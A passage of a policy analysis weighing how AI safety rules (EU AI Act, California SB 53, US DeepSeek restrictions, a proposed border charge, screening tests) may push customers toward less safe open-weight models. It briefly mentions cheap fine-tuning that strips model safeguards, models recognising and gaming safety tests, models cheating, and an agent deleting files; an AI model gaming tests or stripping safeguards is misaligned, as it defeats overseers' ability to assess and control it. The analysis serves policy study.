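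### What European and Californian law covers

On paper, the EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU. Under European Commission guidelines, if a developer forbids use of its model in the EU but another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, that other company counts as the model's provider.

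Developers of open-source models are exempt from supplying the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

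These safety duties largely don't apply to smaller models. Gomes notes that the guidelines use a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. He adds that many capable models below the higher threshold can run on ordinary computers, though rules about the final product may still apply.

The Act is harder to apply to modified models. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. By The Future Society's estimates, even a model trained with 10²⁴ operations requires an investment of €61 million, whereas a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards. Gomes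 cites British government research in which a few dozen training examples removed a model's safeguards within minutes. The threshold spares companies paperwork for small, harmless adaptations, but it also exempts the modifications that matter most for safety.

Whether the Act covers a Chinese open-weight model in practice depends on enforcement. The Commission can fine a developer or require it to withdraw a model from the market. But a company with no staff or assets in Europe has less to lose, and nobody can withdraw copies already on customers' machines. The general-purpose duties also normally fall on the developer, not on a company that only hosts an unmodified copy.

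California's SB 53 is narrower. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training. They must publish a report when they release a new model, notify the state of serious safety incidents and not punish whistleblowers. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must also publish how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe, meaning an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

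SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, and its definitions don't depend on where a developer is based. But it places no duties on hosts or deployers and doesn't require models to reach a set level of safety, so it gives customers very little reason to leave covered systems. Without a required level of safety, some covered systems may continue to fail a safety test, so u_c, the share of remaining covered systems that are unsafe, could stay well above zero.

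### American restrictions on Chinese models

By November 2026, the United States had restricted government use of models from one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, but had not banned private companies from using Chinese models. States acted first. Early in 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia limited the use of DeepSeek through executive action, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed banning it from government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). In December 2025, Congress passed a law aimed at the use of DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems.

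The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the order, which also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The order is dated 24 July, but the government didn't publish it until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began in July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication.

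DHS acted under a 2018 law on federal supply chain risks. The law lets DHS exclude a supplier from civilian agencies, and the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence can exclude suppliers from their own agencies. The first order under the law, issued in 2025, imposed immediate duties on contractors, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

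The DeepSeek order isn't a good model for a safety requirement, because it names a company instead of setting a test. DHS was mainly worried that data would reach the Chinese government, yet the order covers products built on DeepSeek's models even if they run entirely on American servers. An agency could also comply by replacing DeepSeek with Kimi K3, so the number of systems that will write exploits might not change.

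A much broader restriction seemed possible in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would investigate signs of copying in Chinese models and didn't rule out sanctions. Their stated concern was theft rather than unsafe behaviour. Some researchers doubted the accusation because Fable 5 had returned to the market only two weeks before K3 came out.

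Start-ups organised against a ban on Chinese open-weight AI. On 22 July, the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and two officials. Its signatories included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reports that they asked for targeted safeguards and warned that a ban would benefit Anthropic and OpenAI. Two days later, larger companies published their own letter against "premature restrictions". Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, links this letter to speculation about new limits on open models.

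OpenAI and Microsoft were among the 32 original signatories of the second letter, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The signatories admitted that nobody can control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need capable models too, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. Microsoft said that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes's *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Many of them also had a commercial interest. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft sells hosting.

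Nobody seems to have measured what the DeepSeek order cost start-ups. It should cost nothing for start-ups that don't sell to civilian agencies, directly or through a contractor. The large figures in the debate concern a wider ban that hadn't happened. Lindy's cost of running models would rise tenfold if a ban forced it to move back from DeepSeek to Claude and its use stayed the same, judging by the saving its founder, Flo Crivello, reports in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026). A typical company that switched from an open-weight model to a closed one would pay about 5.4 times as much, at the average prices Menlo Ventures reports.

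Many start-ups could avoid much of that increase by choosing an American open-weight model. In early December, the best American one was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. For routine work, that lag might matter less than paying five times as much. A ban would then mostly move customers from Chinese open-weight models to American ones, and its effect on the number of unsafe systems would depend on how safe the American model was.

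### A charge instead of a ban

A border adjustment would impose a charge on foreign or open-weight systems for the safeguards they lack. The idea comes from carbon policy. In modelling studies, border charges and similar measures are associated with less leakage, which is the shift of emissions to places with weaker rules. No government appears to have tried a border adjustment for AI.

The next table applies a 20% alignment tax to Menlo's average prices, in dollars per million tokens.

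| Policy | Covered closed model | Open-weight model | Saving from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety requirement | $0.70 | $0.13 | 81% |
| Requirement only | $0.84 | $0.13 | 85% |
| Requirement and 20% charge | $0.84 | $0.156 | 81% |
| Requirement and charge of $0.14 | $0.84 | $0.27 | 68% |

A 20% charge restores the original percentage saving, so the requirement no longer makes switching more attractive in relative terms. Restoring the original price gap in cents takes a 14-cent charge, which more than doubles the price of the open-weight model. The right amount depends on what the missing safeguard would cost. A filter's computing cost tends to grow with the size of the model it protects, which favours the percentage charge.

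Unlike a ban, either charge would let start-ups keep most of their savings. But a charge alone doesn't make a system safer. A factory's carbon payment at least reflects the harm done, whereas an unfiltered model is just as likely to write an exploit after its host pays 2.6 cents. The government should therefore waive the charge for any host or foreign developer whose service passes the safety test. This would reward safer substitutes as well as discourage unsafe ones.

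The main obstacle is collecting the tax. A government can tax what hosts and foreign developers bill their customers, though it may struggle to make a foreign seller pay. But if a company downloads weights for free and runs them in-house, customs officers have no import to value. China might also retaliate. Its foreign ministry objected to the DeepSeek order as an overextension of national security, even though the order covered only government purchases.

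### Aiming at the most dangerous systems

A requirement can backfire only by driving customers away from systems that were already safe, so it helps to put most of the cost on unsafe ones. One way is to give every covered model a quick screening test and require expensive measures only of those that fail.

Suppose screening raises the price of all 1,000 covered systems by 1%, and the 50 that fail must then adopt measures that add another 20%. With an elasticity of one, users abandon about nine of the safe systems and nine of the unsafe ones. If half of those users choose substitutes and 60% of the substitutes are unsafe, this adds about five unsafe systems. The total number of unsafe systems still falls by about 45, whereas a 20% tax on all covered systems left it unchanged.

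The real result could be even better, because customers of a developer that fails the test can move to a covered developer that passed and avoid the higher tax. Customers' sensitivity to one developer's price made the broad tax look dangerous, but here it would help the law by moving them to safer systems.

Screening fails if the test misses the danger. Advanced models can often recognise when they are being tested, and a developer could train its model to behave well only on that test. The public results still suggest that screening is worth trying, because closed models' cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, and even a crude test can separate models that far apart. Size thresholds like those in SB 53 are easier to apply but don't distinguish careful large developers from careless ones.

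Lawmakers can also focus rules on the kinds of danger for which substitutes are weakest. In August, Anthropic said Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon capabilities that they couldn't find anywhere else. If that is right, blocking such help reduces harm even if every attacker switches, because they would switch to a less useful tool. By contrast, Anthropic reported that many weaker models could also find the software flaws behind June's suspension. Regulators would need to compare restricted models with the alternatives after each major open-weight release, and drop a restriction once attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

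### How much displacement should worry lawmakers

Some critics consider rules for closed models futile unless governments also control open weights. Their best argument is that someone planning a crime will choose whichever model helps most, and the best open-weight model is only about three months behind. A rule for closed models therefore delays the attacker by about three months but burdens honest customers permanently. The joint British and American test partly supports this argument, since Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, so the delay still keeps a considerably better tool from attackers and gives defenders time to repair their systems.

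The futility argument is much weaker for accidents, because an agent can delete a colleague's files without anyone having chosen the most dangerous model available. At a 20% tax and the lowest elasticity, 977 of 1,000 covered systems stay in use, and a requirement can make all of them less likely to cause such an accident. Controls on open weights are also hard to enforce, because a domestic law can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model.

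Gomes objects in "The Open-Weight Paradox" that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives users to foreign providers, hidden use at work and private machines, where regulators see less. The countries with the least computing power would suffer most. He cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. A downloaded model may be the only kind the other countries can run under their own control.

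His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not how many would evade a safety requirement. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees at their organisations were using prohibited AI tools. An organisation counts even if only one employee does this, so the share of workers could be small. He also describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of advanced chips despite American export controls. Smuggling chips, like using VPNs to reach blocked pornography sites, is a response to being cut off altogether, so it is little evidence of how customers would respond to a 2% price rise.

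Gomes's proposed remedies are more persuasive than his prediction. One is a monitored cloud service with subsidised access, which would work much like vetted access and keep many legitimate users visible to regulators. His preferred remedy is to leave weights open and build controls into chips, which would verify what they were running and limit large unapproved jobs. These controls could cover in-house models that no other rule can reach. But replacing existing chips would take years, small models would escape the controls because they run on ordinary computers, and hardware that reports on its owner raises civil liberties problems.

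Supporters of regulation can also fairly complain that companies can invoke displacement against any rule, even one that costs almost nothing. Suppose a documentation requirement adds 1% to prices, and customers are as sensitive as those who responded to the Terra discount, with an elasticity of 1.9. Customers would stop using about 19 of 1,000 systems and replace about six of those with unsafe substitutes. If the requirement made the 50 unsafe covered systems pass, displacement would undo only about a ninth of the benefit. With the group elasticity of 0.13, it would undo less than 1%.

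Anyone who opposes a rule because of displacement should therefore have to give figures for the tax, the group elasticity, the diversion share and the safety of the substitutes. Supporters should have to show that the rule makes covered systems safer, because a rule that changes nothing isn't worth even a small tax. Concern about displacement deserves the most weight for broad filters and mandatory waits, since both can impose a tax many times larger than the paperwork does.

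| Option | Term it changes | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing standards | λ | Several governments want similar tests; many developers are small, or reviews delay releases |
| Public safety research | λ and u₁ | Safeguards are expensive; other developers and hosts can copy the results |
| Vetted access | λ and d | A few legitimate professions bear most of the loss; the developer can check identities quickly |
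| Duties on hosts | d or u₁ | Most departing customers rent models from domestic hosts |
| Duties on deployers | d or u₁ | The danger comes from a particular use; the companies are few and large |
| Conditions for government suppliers | d | The government is a major customer; auditors can identify the model inside a product |
| Ban on named substitutes | d | Few people use them privately; a safer alternative costs about the same |
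| Border adjustment with a waiver | d and u₁ | Most substitutes come with a bill; their sellers can add safeguards |
| Screening before expensive duties | λ | Most covered systems are already safe; a cheap test finds the exceptions |
| Rules for selected dangers | u₀ and h₁ | Covered systems offer dangerous help that substitutes can't match |
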